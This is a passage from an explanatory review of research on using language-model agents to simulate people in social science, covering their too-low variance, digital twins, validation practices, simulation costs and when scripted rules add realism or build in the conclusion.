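Similarity between agents is less of a problem in other cases. Schelling's grid separates into blocks even when all the residents have the same preferences. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the claims rather than giving up on the method. If the agents' average behavior is right but varies too little, a simulation may still show a broad pattern, such as whether a group becomes segregated. Exact proportions are less trustworthy, and social scientists can learn little from one agent's path through the simulation.

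Wu and colleagues also reviewed 21 prominent simulation studies from 2023 to 2025. Fourteen compared the agents with some evidence about people. All 14 checked the mean, but only nine checked the variance. Seven of those nine found that the agents varied less than people, and neither of the other two claimed to have matched human variance. Nine of the 21 studies addressed questions that depend heavily on variety, such as how opinions polarise, and only four of those checked both mean and variance. The review covered papers from leading conferences and highly cited work rather than a random sample, but less prominent studies probably don't check more carefully.

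#### Evidence published in 2026

Papers from 2026 suggest that the problem has persisted. Several concern *digital twins*, agents that a researcher builds from one real person's answers and tests on that person's other answers. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) reports that one large set of twins reached 87.7% of the accuracy possible given how consistently people answer. But the twins' answers varied markedly less than people's, and on new kinds of material their correlation with the answers of the people they represented was only about 0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the differences between people. A twin can be accurate despite a low correlation because the typical answer is often close to the person's own.

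*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study in which twins varied less than people on 154 of 164 outcomes. It also cites a finding that 68% to 83% of effects that were absent in people became statistically significant in simulated data. Low variety is a likely reason for the second finding. If two groups of 500 people differ by 0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 1, the difference is about 1.6 times its standard error, which isn't significant. If simulated people show the same difference with half the standard deviation, the ratio doubles to about 3.2, which is significant.

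*The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) tested whole populations by having each model play 1,144 personas and comparing their answers to a personality questionnaire with those of 2,058 people. The agents covered between 6% and 80% of the range of human answers, depending on the model. They formed a few clusters near the human average, and no model came close to the complexity of the human data. Adding more personas didn't help. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) tested models against records of what real users did over long periods. With every model, the simulated users were harder to tell apart than the real ones.

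Longer persona descriptions don't seem to solve the problem either. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026), more complex personas made agents more alike and often made the simulation less accurate, although some combinations of traits worked well. The source of the detail may matter, though. *Mind the Gaps* also describes agents based on people's own extensive reports about themselves, whose accuracy varied less between social groups than that of agents based on demographic labels.

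Taillandier and colleagues warn of a different error, in which strong instructions to be distinctive turn agents into caricatures. Extra training has not been a reliable remedy so far. In *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, Krabbe and Shi (2026) trained two small models on about 582,000 texts labelled by personality type. The models then played pairs of characters in three scenes, such as an argument between neighbours over wearing a mask. Three other models tried to identify the characters' personalities and did no better with the trained versions than with the originals. But their answers often differed, so the test may have been too crude to detect an improvement.

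*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. Models received a persona, a text with political content and an experimental condition, and their ratings reproduced several patterns in how people update their beliefs. The comparison covered only group results, and the researchers still recommend human data for estimating the size of an effect. These papers also don't show how models released after their tests would behave. The average persona results from how companies have trained models so far, and a model trained to imitate varied people rather than to assist them might not have it.

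### Agents that are too detailed to explain anything

Suppose someone did train such a model. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2026), in *Too human to model*, argue that lifelike agents would still make poor models, because a model is useful for what it leaves out. They develop the argument through a thought experiment based on a classic formula for how a new product spreads, the Bass model:

*f* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*).

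Here *F* is the share of people who already have the product, and *f* is the share who adopt it in the next step, usually a year. *p* stands for advertising and *q* for the influence of other people. With *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.15, 1% of the population adopts the product in the first year. In a year that starts with half the population owning it, another 4.25% of the population adopts it. A researcher can raise *q* alone and see adoption speed up in later years.

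Zeng and colleagues then imagine replacing the formula with 100 language-model agents, including Novy, who loves new technology, and Stony, who is set in his ways. The first difficulty is that a conversation takes minutes, while each step of the model represents a year. Either one chat between Novy and Stony has to represent a year of changing opinions, or the simulation has to generate a year of conversation, most of it trivial.

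Every solution requires more scripting. Real acquaintances talk about the weather, so the designer has to tell the agents to discuss the product. The agents may never reach a decision, so the designer limits the number of turns. If a rule requires anyone who has seen six advertisements to buy, the conversations become irrelevant. Stony also has to remain recognisably the same character while his views change over the decades, and he shouldn't give in just because Novy mentions a demonstration that never happened.

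When the simulation ends, the researcher has thousands of pages of dialogue and an adoption curve. If the curve rises too fast, there is no parameter *q* to lower. The cause could be a persona, the memory system, the wording of an advertisement or something inside the language model. Zeng and colleagues conclude that such agents fall into an "uncanny valley". They are more realistic than rule-based agents but still recognisably not human, and they lack the clarity of simple rules. On this view, adding a partial script can reduce realism without making the simulation easy to understand.

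Defenders of free agents can reasonably answer the point about causes by noting that psychologists can't read the cause of a decision in a participant's brain either, so they change one thing at random and compare the results. A researcher could likewise run Novy and Stony's town many times with advertisements and many times without. The difference would show what the advertisements did in the simulation, without anyone having to read the dialogue. Changing only one thing is difficult because agents are so sensitive to wording, so each advertisement would need several versions. The experiment would therefore take more runs, but it would still be possible.

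The point about time is stronger for slow processes such as the spread of solar panels, but it hardly applies to a negotiation or a mock trial. Zeng and colleagues accept this and recommend language-model agents where talk is the subject of study, events unfold at the pace of conversation and characters don't need to change much, as in classroom exercises and clinical role-play. They built no simulation, so they can describe the choices a designer would face but not how badly each compromise would turn out.

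### What counts as evidence of realism

Larooij and Törnberg think the real problem is validation, which means testing whether a simulation represents its subject well enough for its purpose. They reviewed 35 studies in which several language-model agents interact to simulate social behaviour. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective assessments, and 22 used them as the main method. In these assessments, researchers, crowdworkers or another language model judge whether the behaviour looks plausible, or the researchers argue that the result resembles a familiar social pattern. Most of the 35 studies based their conclusions on a single run.

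One person classified all the studies. The search dates from March 2025, so practice may have improved since. About half of the studies included some objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg count as progress over older agent-based models. Careful comparisons often showed that the agents were less like people than they had seemed. Their messages were longer, more polite and more articulate than people's. In one simulation of Reddit, agents also followed other users' early votes more than people did.

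Even a comparison with human data can test the wrong thing. If a study asks how a news feed affects what people share, its agents need to share posts as people do, and evidence that their posts sound human is of little use.

Cost is part of the reason for the single runs. Larooij and Törnberg describe a simulation in which 100 agents each have 10 interactions in each of 100 steps, which takes 100,000 calls to the model. At 2025 prices, one run cost $5 with a very cheap model and $100 with a better one. Testing every combination of ten values for two settings, ten times each, takes 1,000 runs and would cost $5,000 or $100,000 (the paper gives the second figure as half a million, which doesn't match its own prices). A rule-based model could do the same runs on an ordinary computer for almost nothing.

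#### Good explanations for bad decisions

Plausibility is a particularly weak test for agents that write well. Taillandier and colleagues use the term *fluency fallacy* for evaluators' failure to tell sound decisions from unsound ones when both come with a fluent explanation. They propose a measure, though they haven't yet applied it. Evaluators rate how plausible each decision seems, and the simulation's records show which decisions were actually sound. The measure is

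*FF* = 1 − AUC,

where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen sound decision gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen unsound one. Suppose two sound decisions get ratings of 0.6 and 0.8, and two unsound ones get 0.7 and 0.9. The sound decision has the higher rating in only one of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.25 and *FF* is 0.75. At 0.5, the evaluators might as well toss a coin, and above 0.5 the explanations are misleading them.

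The obvious safeguard is to hide the dialogue and show evaluators only what each agent did, such as how much it paid and where it went. Taillandier and colleagues also suggest testing whether the conversations matter by replacing the agents with ones that never interact and that choose their actions at random, with the same frequencies as the originals. If the society develops in the same way, the conversations probably contributed nothing to the result.

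Li and Tao draw a similar distinction between playing a role plausibly and deciding as a person in that role would. They add that even perfect copies of people would not be enough, because much of social life depends on what the surroundings reward, forbid and make visible. The same users may behave differently under another recommendation algorithm or set of moderation rules. Li and Tao therefore want designers to write these mechanisms down and change them one at a time. They acknowledge the worry that this would bring back the rigidity of older models and reduce agents to "narrative wrappers" around fixed rules. They answer that writing down even an approximate rule lets others criticise it, while assumptions hidden in a prompt usually go unchallenged.

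#### Limits of human data

The demand for human data also has limits. Researchers often simulate a policy because nobody has tried it, so no human results exist. And a match doesn't prove that the agents work as people do, because different rules can produce the same overall pattern. The Chicago simulation, for example, brought overall segregation closer to the census but probably made the map less accurate. Taillandier and colleagues point to the established remedy of requiring a model to match several patterns at once, at different scales. Leakage can also create a false match, and *Distribution-First Population Simulation* cites a finding that only one of 53 studies controlled for it.

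Some models, such as Schelling's grid, are useful without matching any particular place. Wu and colleagues think that social simulation should mostly aim for general explanations like Schelling's, rather than detailed copies of reality. But Schelling's rule fits in one sentence, and it is easy to see why it works. Larooij and Törnberg point out that language-model agents lack this simplicity, so a mismatch with reality is harder to justify. They suggest that such agents may be most useful early on, for trying out ideas that researchers then test by other means.

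### When a script adds realism and when it assumes the answer

Experts found the simulated counselling clients more realistic with a state machine than without one, so free agents are not lifelike by default. A script can make an agent more realistic by correcting a bias in the model.

A public meeting is another case where this could help. Suppose a council plans to close a village school, and a survey finds that 60 of 100 parents support the plan and 40 oppose it. The council simulates a meeting, using free agents who start with the parents' real positions. After an hour of courteous discussion, 95 agents support the plan. Taillandier and colleagues propose an index for this sort of convergence:

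*DHI* = 1 − (variance now / variance at the start).

If support counts as 1 and opposition as 0, the variance falls from 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 to 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and the index is 0.80.

Suppose the designer adds a script that gives each opponent a specific objection, such as a dangerous road on the way to the next school, and doesn't let them change sides until someone has dealt with it. With the script, 10 opponents change sides, and the index is only 0.125. If records of similar meetings show that about a tenth of parents usually change their minds, the script makes the simulation more realistic. Unlike the initial number of opponents, which the designer set at 40, the number who change sides is still a result of the simulation, because the script doesn't determine whose objections the other agents will answer.

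A script can also build in the conclusion that the simulation is meant to test. Suppose a researcher wants to know why people hoard flour when they hear of a shortage. She suspects imitation, so her script makes every household buy extra flour once two of its neighbours have done so. A language model writes what the households say, and one says that the family next door must know something. Simulated sales start slowly and then soar, as they did in a real shortage. The researcher reports that hoarding spreads by imitation and quotes the household's remark as evidence.

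But the households could hardly have acted differently, because the script determined their decisions and the model then wrote reasons for them. A different script, in which households ignore their neighbours and buy extra when the shelves look half empty, could produce a similar sales curve. The open endings at the forge may also have come directly from the characters' instructions.

Running the flour simulation a hundred times wouldn't reveal the mistake, because every run contains the same rule. The researcher needs a case where the two scripts predict different results. If hoarding spreads by imitation, neighbours who use different shops should start hoarding at about the same time. If people hoard because they see half-empty shelves, customers of the same shop should start together, even if they live far apart. The researcher could use shop records and customers' addresses to check which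 happened in the real shortage.
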